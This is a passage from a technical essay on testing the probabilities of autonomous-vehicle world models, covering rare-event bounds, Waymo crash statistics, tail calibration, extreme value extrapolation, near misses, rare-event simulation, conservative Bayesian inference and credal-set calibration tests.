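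Confirming the model's figure takes 3 million collision-free trips, a hundred times as many. The amount of data needed depends on the true rate when refuting a figure and on the claimed rate when confirming it. Large underestimates of the risk therefore take fairly little data to find, but small ones take much more. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000,000, the model predicts 10 collisions in 10 million trips and the vehicle has about 20. A test at the 5% level then has an 84% chance of rejecting the model.

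If the model gives a different probability for each trip, the engineer adds the probabilities to get the expected number of collisions and compares it with the observed count. This tests only the total, so it can miss an overestimate by day that offsets an underestimate at night.

### Why ECE and average scores miss the error

The error of a factor of 100 barely changes the usual measures of calibration. With p = 0.000001 and r = 0.0001, the excess over a correct forecast is:

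| Measure | Formula | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | \|r − p\| | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | (r − p)² | 0.00000001 |
| Log score | r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) | 0.00036 nats |

A team that accepts an ECE of 0.01 would accept this model despite its error. The log score is the most sensitive to that error, but the 13.8-nat penalty for a single collision adds less than 0.0005 nats to the average over 30,000 trips. The braking forecasts scored 0.404 nats on average, so in a combined score for braking and collisions, the collision error would be smaller than the ordinary noise in the braking part.

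The engineer should therefore test the harm event separately, using counts, and report the ratio of observed to predicted collisions alongside the Clopper-Pearson limits.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation faced this problem long before learned world models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system exactly at that limit would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

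They then examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from how the failure probability falls as programmers fix bugs. In one program, it fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

The other was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, that happens about three times in a trillion inputs. The calculation assumes independence, and showing that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as before. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million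 inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that for ultrareliable software, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

A world model can have the same weakness. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the sensors miss a pedestrian and 1 in 1,000 that the brakes respond late, and multiplies them to get 1 in 1,000,000 for both. Tens of thousands of trips would be enough to check each factor roughly. But if heavy rain causes both faults, they could occur together almost as often as each one does, and the product would be too low by a factor of up to 1,000.

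Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. For the same target, a system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input would need only 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others. The exception does not apply to checking a world model in real traffic, because engineers cannot speed the traffic up.

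### How many miles would show that a vehicle is safe?

Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in 2016. In Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the benchmark is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They ask how far a fleet has to drive to show different things about its own rate:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
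|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human one, detected 80% of the time | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing. Near misses and extrapolation from milder events can also provide evidence, but using them requires further assumptions.

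Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is correct because deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it raises the required distance only from 275 million to 291 million miles.

### What driverless fleets have logged since

Robotaxis have now driven about that distance. Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the pace of about 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it would have passed 275 million miles in July. These miles came mostly from commercial service rather than testing before release, so they do not contradict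 Kalra and Paddock's conclusion.

The mileage is enough to compare injury rates. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% reduction is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for three crashes is 2.9 per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 21. Even if Waymo's benchmark were off by a factor of two, its vehicles would still have a lower rate of these crashes.

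An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, found a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would probably report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

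Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. They are included in the category with about three crashes, so that category's upper limit of 2.9 per 100 million miles also applies to them, but this limit is well above the national benchmark of 1.09. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the limit falls to 1.1, roughly equal to the benchmark. To show that it is no worse than the benchmark, the fleet needs about 435 million miles if one was fatal and 578 million if two were. The national figure is also an imprecise comparison because it includes motorways and motorcycles, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

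Small improvements would take decades to detect, since the fleet would need about 55 years to drive 11 billion miles at its current pace. Large improvements would take far fewer miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, in line with its injury rate, it would have an 87% chance of at most two fatal crashes in 578 million miles. It could reach that distance around the start of 2028.

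Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, so they are not a substitute for checking the simulator's own probabilities.

A large fleet can quickly collect the data to check a bound on harm per trip. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo makes more than 500,000 paid trips a week, or 3 million in about six weeks. That is enough to check a bound of one in a million per trip, but only once thousands of vehicles are already on the road. The harm must also be rare enough to meet the bound, and minor collisions happen far more often than once in a million trips.

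### When trips are not independent

All these figures assume that trips are independent and equally risky. Suppose the delivery fleet makes 10,000 trips a day for 300 days, or 3 million trips. Collisions happen only on days with black ice, which covers the city one day in 1,000, and on those days one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision. The average rate is one collision per million trips. If trips were independent, a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of no collisions. Here the chance is 74%, because most 300-day periods have no black ice.

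The loss of information can be expressed as an effective sample size. If trips come in groups of m, and two trips in the same group have correlation ρ, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, m is 10,000 and ρ is only 0.001, a correlation few engineers would notice, but it means the 3 million trips carry only as much information as about 270,000 independent ones. The clean record supports a bound of about 11 in a million, rather than the 1 in a million that 3 million independent trips would give. Adding vehicles in the same city hardly helps. The operator needs about 3,000 days, or eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such day, although running in several cities with separate weather would shorten this.

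Software updates divide the sample further because, strictly, each one creates a new policy, and the earlier miles were driven by the old one. Waymo pools all its versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and it assesses each release separately before deployment. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the programme's overall effect, and if the software keeps improving, the pooled rate overstates the current risk. But pooling can conceal a bad release. If a new version were ten times as likely as the average so far to cause a serious crash, it would still have a 58% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. If Waymo replaced its software every quarter and counted only the current version, a quarter without a fatal crash would give a 95% upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national death rate.

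Conditions can also change after the data are collected. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would invalidate the inference from past miles. The benchmark changes too. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas with almost no snow, leaves out motorways, and cannot match the time of day. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its vehicle, but an empty car has no passengers to injure, so a bound on the risk to passengers should use only the miles with passengers on board.

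## What can be tested about extreme outcomes with little data?

When collisions are too rare to count, the most extreme events on record, such as the longest stops, still carry some information. But comparing models only on how well they predicted the worst events favors models that always predict disaster.

Suppose the delivery vehicle slips on 20 of 1,000 trips. One model gives every trip a 2% probability of a slip, and another gives every trip 90%. On the 20 trips with a slip, the average log score, where lower is better, is 3.9 nats for the 2% model and 0.1 for the 90% model. Over all 1,000 trips, it is 0.10 for the 2% model and 2.26 for the 90% model, because the 90% model also gave a high slip probability to the 980 trips without a slip.

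*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same happens with full predictive distributions. In its simulation, the outcome is a mean that the forecaster knows plus a larger random error. A perfect forecaster states the true distribution, and an "extremist" shifts it upwards by 2.5 every time. The average log score over all cases, where lower is better, is 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with 1.88 against 2.30. An outcome of 3 comes mostly from the random error. The perfect forecaster will have predicted about 1, which looks like a failure to anyone who examines only the large outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that reviews its demand forecasts only after strawberries sell out, when even calibrated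 forecasts look too low.

The remedy is to choose the important region in advance and score every forecast on it, whatever happens. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by counting only distances beyond a threshold t in the integral:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx$$

Even after an ordinary stop, the score penalizes a model for any probability it placed beyond t. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with t at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a forecaster who ignores the known mean and always gives the overall distribution scores 0.019, so the score barely distinguishes using that information from ignoring it.

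Weighting scores toward the tail also adds no data. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with a heavier-tailed alternative, using samples expected to contain about five tail observations. Far out in the tail, a test based on the ordinary log score detected the difference more often than tests based on weighted scores. If one of the two models is right, the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio over all the data, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the log score test is very close to it.

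### Why average scores barely register the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that the problem affects every proper score. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a much heavier tail. A model mixes them, drawing from F with a small probability λ and from G otherwise. Call this mixture F_λ, and write S(Q, P) for the expected score of forecast Q when outcomes follow P. Then

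$$S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[S(G,F)-S(F,F)\big]$$

The proof uses propriety twice. If outcomes followed F_λ, forecasting F_λ would score at least as well as forecasting G, and if they followed F, forecasting F would score at least as well as forecasting F_λ. Splitting the expected scores under F_λ into their G and F parts and rearranging gives the inequality. The bracketed term does not depend on λ, so the excess score goes to zero as λ does. But for any λ above zero, the mixture's far tail is as heavy as F's.

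A model can also err in the dangerous direction. Suppose 1 in 100,000 stops happens on black ice and takes about 40 metres instead of 10, and the model omits ice. Its expected CRPS exceeds the minimum by the squared gap between the true and predicted cumulative distributions, integrated over all distances. This excess is about (1/100,000)² × 30 metres, or three billionths of a metre.

The theorem concerns properties of the limiting tail, such as how fast the probabilities fall or the largest possible value. The probability of a stop longer than 15 metres can still be scored, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles are also better suited to scoring, although practical samples may be too small to compare forecasts well. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) write in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not avoid the theorem.

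### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Tail calibration has two parts. The rate at which outcomes exceed a high threshold must match the forecast rate, and the sizes of the excesses must match the forecast distribution of excesses. For records i = 1, …, n with forecasts F_i and outcomes y_i, the engineer computes

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\#\{i:y_i>t\}}{\sum_i\big(1-F_i(t)\big)},\qquad z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\ \text{ for } y_i>t$$

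The ratio should be close to 1, and a value above 1 means the model predicts too few long stops. The z values are PITs for the part of the distribution beyond t, so they should be uniform. For the stop on wet cobbles, where the model predicted 14 metres with a standard deviation of 2 and the vehicle took 17, z at a threshold of 15 metres is (0.933 − 0.691)/(1 − 0.691), or 0.78. The formal definition lets t rise towards the largest possible outcome, but in practice t has to stay low enough to leave enough records above it.

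A forecast with a perfectly flat PIT histogram can fail this test. One example is a forecaster who averages the true stopping-distance distribution with a copy shifted by a metre in a random direction. Stops more than 3 metres above the yearly average happen 1.7% of the time, but this forecaster gives them a probability of 2.9%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.59.

The occurrence ratio can be right even when the predicted sizes of the excesses are wrong. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster that, translated to the vehicle, has the right frequency of slippery roads but no information about which days are slippery. It predicts the correct overall rate of long stops at every threshold. But the longest stops happen on the slipperiest days, when it usually predicts ordinary roads, so the real excesses are far larger than it predicts and the z values cluster near 1.

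Allen and colleagues compared two statistical corrections of the European weather centre's ensemble, one using a logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes, on 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe. Both looked calibrated overall, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. But its tail was much too light for heavy rain, so an evaluator who relied on CRPS would have picked the worse model for flood warnings. The other version looked far better in the tail, although formal tests still found some errors. Those tests treat all records as independent, but records from neighboring stations on the same wet day are not.

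*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied the same check to temperatures over all land areas in 2022. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. At three days ahead, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble predicted. For the two AI weather models, the ratio was between 0.94 and 0.97. A statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.72, so it predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. On the records alone, it looked as good as the AI models, with 9–16% of records above its entire ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI models. Its overprediction showed up only when forecasts for days without a record were also counted. The data cover a single year, and one heatwave sets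 records in many neighboring places at once, so the number of independent events is much smaller than the number of records.

### Training models for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to build tail calibration into training. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 weather stations, using 21 months of data for training and the following 15 for testing. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, as extreme. They used a linear statistical model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a neural network that generates samples. When trained on the CRPS alone, none was reliably calibrated in the tail.

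They then added either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective. The table gives the change in miscalibration on the test data, where negative is better.

| Model | Tail, direct penalty | Tail, weighted score | Overall, direct penalty | Overall, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | −65% | −45% | +187% | +14% |
| Network with a parametric distribution | −2% | −49% | +16% | −10% |
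| Network that generates samples | −57% | −49% | +42% | −1% |

The weighted score gave steadier gains with a smaller trade-off. The 187% increase in the linear model's overall miscalibration is less alarming than it looks, because that miscalibration was small to begin with and the tail improved by more in absolute terms.

Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times, changing only the random starting weights and the randomness in training. The CRPS and the overall calibration hardly varied, but the parametric network's tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. This is the most important result for a safety case, because a team that selects a training run by average score is choosing its tail calibration almost at random. The team therefore has to repeat the tail check on the exact network it deploys. Correcting the model's whole distribution afterwards does not necessarily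 improve tail calibration, as Wessel and Allen (2026) found in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*.

### Extrapolating beyond the records

With 200 stops above 15 metres, an engineer can check the occurrence ratio to within about 14%. With none above 25 metres, the records give no direct estimate, and the engineer has to extrapolate. Extreme value theory supplies a formula for this. Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess x over a high threshold t approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

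$$P(Y>t+x\mid Y>t)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast the probabilities fall. When ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy and the probabilities fall like a power of x. When ξ is 0, they decay exponentially, and when ξ is below 0, there is a largest possible value. Fitting this curve to all outcomes above a threshold is called the peaks-over-threshold method.

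Suppose 200 of 10,000 hard stops exceed 15 metres, and the best fit is σ = 1 metre and ξ = 0.1. The return level is the distance that the vehicle exceeds on average once in m stops. With ζ as the share of stops above the threshold, here 0.02,

$$x_m=t+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\big[(m\zeta)^{\xi}-1\big]$$

For a million stops this gives 15 + 10 × (20,000^0.1 − 1), or about 32 metres. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√200, or 0.08, so ξ could plausibly be between −0.05 and 0.25, and the return level between about 24 and 53 metres. The probability of a stop beyond 25 metres is 1 in 51,000 under the fitted curve and 1 in 400,000 under an exponential curve with the same average excess. A sample of 200 excesses is too small to tell the two curves apart.

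The engineer can also fit the curve to the model's simulated stops and compare the two fits. Allen and colleagues prove that tail calibration amounts to having the correct ξ and σ if the real outcomes and the forecasts both have tails of this form and the occurrence ratio is right.

All of this assumes that the process behind moderately long stops also produces the extreme ones. If the 200 long stops happened on wet leaves, they give no information about black ice. The fitted probability of a stop longer than 40 metres is 1 in 14 million. If 1 in 100,000 stops is on black ice and exceeds 40 metres, the true probability is about 140 times higher, and there is still a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 recorded stops was on ice. The fit also depends on the mix of situations. Excesses can be exponential on each street and still follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution when the engineer pools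 streets of different slipperiness, so a policy that chooses other streets has a different tail.

### Near misses

An engineer can apply the same extrapolation to collisions by recording the smallest gap between the vehicle and anyone else on each trip. Near misses are the moderate cases, with small gaps, and a collision is a gap of zero.

Evidence from road traffic is encouraging but modest. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) filmed twelve signalized junctions and measured how narrowly crossing vehicles missed each other. They extrapolated to a gap of zero to estimate crashes, and the estimates fell within the statistical range of police crash records at seven of the twelve junctions. The American 100-Car study, which put cameras and sensors in ordinary drivers' cars, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues (2010) found that the frequencies of the two were strongly related,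 but that including near-crashes tended to make risk factors look weaker than crashes alone did.

The ratio of 11 near-crashes to one crash comes from human drivers, and an automated vehicle's ratio may be very different. The delivery vehicle probably logs a near miss when it brakes hard for someone. If its sensors never detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, it doesn't brake, so the log contains no near miss before the collision. An operator could then see near misses fall while this risk stays the same. Refineries have a similar problem, because slips and falls have different causes from explosions. After the 2005 Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people, an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury at its US refineries for evidence that its processes were safe.

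Near misses are still useful for testing a world model. If the model predicts 50 gaps below half a metre in a month and the vehicle has 100, the engineer has found an error long before any collision. If the counts match, the engineer still has to assume that the model is also accurate for collisions, where the gap is zero.

### Computing the model's own tail

Estimating how often the model itself produces collisions is much easier, because an engineer can run the model as often as the computing budget allows. With plain simulation, estimating a collision probability of 1 in 1,000,000 to within a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million rollouts. Two methods greatly reduce this number.

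Importance sampling simulates rare causes more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. In the earlier model, missed pedestrians and late brakes are independent faults, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a collision needs both, the engineer can simulate each fault with probability 0.5 and give every resulting collision a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. About 250 of 1,000 rollouts then end in a collision, so the estimated collision probability is 0.25 × 0.000004, or 1 in 1,000,000, with a standard error of about 5% of the estimate.

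Multilevel splitting breaks the path to a collision into stages, such as gaps of 10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres. The engineer runs 10,000 rollouts, keeps those that reach the first gap, restarts 10,000 copies from the states they reached, and repeats this for each later gap. If a tenth of the rollouts reach each stage, the estimated collision probability after six stages is 1 in 1,000,000. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 7% of the estimate after 60,000 partial rollouts, whereas 60,000 ordinary rollouts would have a 94% chance of showing no collision. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state with fresh randomness.

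Both methods estimate Q(H), the model's probability of harm in the harm inequality, but neither changes the distance between the model and the world. An engineer can't tell from a standard error of 5% that heavy rain may cause both faults together. Importance sampling can also miss part of the model's own tail if the engineer makes the wrong causes more frequent in the simulation. The simulated collisions are still useful as a list of situations to stage on a test track.

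### Adding prior confidence

Engineers usually know more about a vehicle than its trip log contains, because they have reviewed its design, tested its parts and operated similar vehicles. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the log, but a full prior distribution over collision rates of one in a million would be mostly invented. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a single belief, such as 90% confidence that the collision probability per trip is at most 1 in 10 million, and uses the least favorable prior consistent with it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach for software in 2011, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2019.

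Let θ be the prior confidence that the collision probability is at most ε, and let b be the bound to establish, with b larger than ε. The least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a clean record is as likely as it can be for a vehicle that violates the bound. After n trips without a collision, Bayes's rule gives

$$\text{confidence in } b\ \ge\ \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

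With ε at 1 in 10 million and b at 1 in 1,000,000, the collision-free trips needed for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence θ | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

The rule of three requires 3 million. Strong prior evidence therefore removes the need for most of the driving, while a weak prior makes the requirement stricter. The weak point is θ, because nobody can check a 90% confidence in one vehicle against frequencies. Others could check the record of an assessor who has been 90% confident about many earlier systems, but few assessors have such a record for rates this low.

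The simple version also fails after a single collision. The stated belief allows a collision probability of practically zero, which would make the observed collision extremely unlikely. The least favorable prior then puts θ near zero, and confidence in the bound falls to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also assuming a smallest possible collision rate, which the engineer must also justify.

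### Breaking an accident into steps

Decomposition replaces one unmeasurable probability with several measurable ones. For a collision with a pedestrian who steps into the road,

$$P(\text{collision})=P(\text{steps out})\times P(\text{late detection}\mid\text{steps out})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{late detection})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to an extreme outcome gives its exact probability if each one holds in the conditions left by the steps before it. Suppose pedestrians step out on 30 of 30,000 trips. On a test track, the vehicle detects a dummy late in 30 of 3,000 staged cases and hits it in 30 of 300 staged late detections. The product of these three rates is 1 in 1,000,000. Taking an upper limit with 98.3% confidence for each rate, so that all three limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000,000 on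 the probability of a collision per trip. Getting that bound from whole trips alone would take about a million trips without a collision, instead of 30,000 trips and 3,300 staged tests.

Multiplying the factors assumes independence, meaning that the sensors are late no more often for a real pedestrian than for a dummy on the test track. If half of real pedestrians step out at dusk, when the sensors are late 5% of the time instead of 1%, the true second factor is 3% and the collision risk is three times the estimate. Engineers can check for such links by staging tests in conditions like dusk, but only in the conditions they think of.

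The product also covers only collisions that follow the listed steps, which leaves out, for example, a cyclist sliding under the rear wheels. The engineer has to bound the unlisted collisions separately, and the only evidence about them is the record of whole trips. After a million trips without an unlisted collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000,000, which doubles the total bound.

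## How can a set of probabilities be tested?

A world model that includes an upper limit, like the 3 in 1,000,000 above, gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one. More generally, a model can give a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not single out one. For example, if pedestrians stepped into the road on 8 of 320 recorded passes of a crossing, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 1% to 5%, and a model may give that interval instead of 2.5%.

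More records would narrow an interval that comes from ignorance. An interval can also represent behavior that nobody knows how to model. Pedestrians may step out more often on sunny afternoons or after they learn that the vehicle yields, and the engineer may be willing to bound the probability without saying how it varies within those bounds.

A verifier handles such a model by assuming the worst case. An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability, and a robust Markov decision process allows more general sets. Let C(s) be the set of distributions over the next state when the vehicle is in state s and follows its policy. The largest possible probability of harm within k steps is

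$$h_k(s)=\max_{Q\in C(s)}\ \sum_{s'}Q(s')\,h_{k-1}(s')$$

where h is 1 in any state that violates the specification. With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. The verifier gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most harmful states first, up to their upper limits. If a pedestrian steps out with probability 1% to 5%, and the vehicle then hits them with probability 0.1% to 0.4%, the worst case is 1 in 5,000 per pass and the best case is 1 in 100,000. Over a round with 20 such crossings, the harm bound is about 1 in 250.

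If the true distribution P of trajectories belongs to the set C of distributions that the model allows, then P(H) is at most the largest Q(H) among the distributions Q in C, and the harm inequality needs no total variation term. Otherwise, the engineer has to add the total variation distance from P to the nearest member of C. Testing a credal model therefore mainly means testing whether P belongs to C.

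### Validity and width

A set is valid if it contains the true distribution in every situation. The vacuous set, which allows every probability from 0 to 1, is always valid, but a verifier that uses it can only show that the probability of harm is at most 1. In *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) therefore ask that a set contain the true distribution and also be as small as possible.

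Suppose the engineer records 1,000 new passes of the crossing. Under the interval of 1% to 5%, the expected number of pedestrians stepping out is between 10 and 50. A count of 30 is consistent with the interval. A count of 58 is above 50, but a probability of exactly 5% would produce at least 58 events about 14% of the time, so it is not enough to reject the interval. A count of 70 is 2.9 standard deviations above 50, and a probability of 5% would produce it only about once in 300 attempts, so the engineer should reject the interval. With a 5% false-alarm rate, every count from 5 to 62 passes. Narrower forecasts fail sooner:

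| Forecast | 30 events | 45 events | 58 events | 70 events | Probability the verifier must use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3% | passes | fails | fails | fails | 3% |
| 2% to 4% | passes | passes | fails | fails | 4% |
| 1% to 5% | passes | passes | passes | fails | 5% |
| 0% to 100% | passes | passes | passes | passes | 100% |

Passing the test is weak evidence against true probabilities just outside the interval. If the true probability were 6%, the interval of 1% to 5% would still pass about 63% of the time.

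The test allows the probability to change from pass to pass. Suppose a random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each pass, and a pedestrian steps out if the number is below that pass's probability. If the probability never exceeds 5%, a pedestrian steps out only on passes where the number is below 0.05. The count therefore can't be higher than it would have been at a constant 5%, however the probability changes and whatever it depends on.

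The frequencies don't need to converge either. Suppose the probability is 1% for 1,000 passes, 5% for the next 10,000, 1% for the next 100,000, and so on. The running frequency then swings between about 1.4% and 4.6% forever. This matters when an engineer wants to narrow an interval. After 30 events in 1,000 passes, 95% limits on a constant probability are about 2.2% and 4.1%. The engineer may replace the original interval with these limits if it represented ignorance about a constant, but 1,000 passes in one season are no reason to narrow an interval that represented pedestrians who may change their habits.

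Pooling day and night trips can hide an invalid interval, just as it hid the night risk when the model gave every trip a 2% chance of an emergency stop. The engineer should therefore also test the interval separately on day trips and night trips.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, turns the comparison into a definition. If forecast i has lower probability l_i and upper probability u_i, and y_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the forecasts are imprecisely calibrated when

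$$\sum_i l_i\ \le\ \sum_i y_i\ \le\ \sum_i u_i$$

The definition makes no allowance for chance, so the count of 58 violates it. An engineer can add a margin at both ends of the allowed range that shrinks, relative to the number of records, as they accumulate. Höltgen notes that the vacuous forecast always satisfies the definition. He applies the definition within groups of cases that have the same stakes, so that the lower and upper sums give a range for the total outcome. For a harmful event, the upper probabilities give the worst total, but his proposition as written uses the lower probabilities, which is right only for good events.

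### Does some mixture of the models fit?

Many credal sets come from an ensemble of separately trained models. The set then contains the members' predictions and all their mixtures, meaning weighted averages. Testing validity directly would require many outcomes from the same situation, which traffic rarely provides. Mortier and colleagues test a weaker property: whether some mixture, with the same weights in every situation, is calibrated. Their test works as follows:

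1. Draw weights at random, generate artificial outcomes from that mixture, and compute its calibration error. Repeat this to learn how large the error gets by chance.
2. Search for the mixture with the smallest calibration error on the real records.
3. Reject the whole set if even that error is larger than chance would explain in 95% of cases.

They applied it to ten ensembles of ten neural networks, one for each combination of data set and architecture. The test rejected one ensemble when they tested only the probability of the most likely class, and six when they tested the probabilities of all classes. The result therefore depends heavily on which probabilities are tested, and a harm event will rarely be the most likely class.

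A set can pass the test and still give poor predictions, as two of their results show. On one image dataset, an ensemble of ten networks passed the test on the most likely class because some mixture of the networks had a calibration error of 0.015, but their plain average had an error of 0.168. An engineer who used the average would have had badly calibrated probabilities. On the same images, a network that switches off 60% of its units at random passed with an accuracy of 30%, compared with 78% for a single ordinary network. Mortier and colleagues suggest that switching off many units may produce larger sets, which are more likely to contain the truth.

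*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* lets the weights vary with the situation, because one member may be better on wet roads and another on dry ones. A neural network learns the weights by minimizing a proper score plus a penalty for miscalibration, and the test then checks the resulting mixture on new records. In simulations with 400 records, the older test was too lenient, rejecting calibrated sets less often than its stated false-alarm rate. The newer test stayed closer to that rate but sometimes exceeded it when the learned weights did not suit the new records.

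Both tests can pass an invalid set, because a calibrated mixture is necessary for validity but not sufficient. In the earlier example, the emergency-stop rate is 1% by day, 11% at night and 2% overall. Suppose one member of an ensemble always gives 1% and another always gives 5%. A mixture of three parts of the first and one part of the second always gives 2%, which is calibrated on average. The set therefore contains the calibrated mixture that both tests check for, but the true night risk is more than twice the highest probability in the set. If the weights can vary, a learner guided by a proper score may well choose 5% at night, and the test would then detect the error. An engineer should not rely on this, and can instead compare the number of stops at night with the number expected at 5%, the upper end of the set.

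### Switching between members

If one member of the set describes the whole round, the step-by-step worst case can be too pessimistic. Suppose a round contains one steep hill and one wet bend. In one member, the brakes are weak and the vehicle can crash only on the hill. In the other, the tyres are worn and it can crash only at the bend. Each member gives a crash probability of 1 in 1,000 for the round. The step-by-step calculation gives about 2 in 1,000, because it assumes weak brakes on the hill and worn tyres at the bend.

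A set that contains such combinations is called rectangular. Making a set rectangular keeps the harm bound safe but loosens it. Mixing with fixed weights fits the assumption that one description holds throughout, and mixing with weights that vary with the situation fits the step-by-step calculation.

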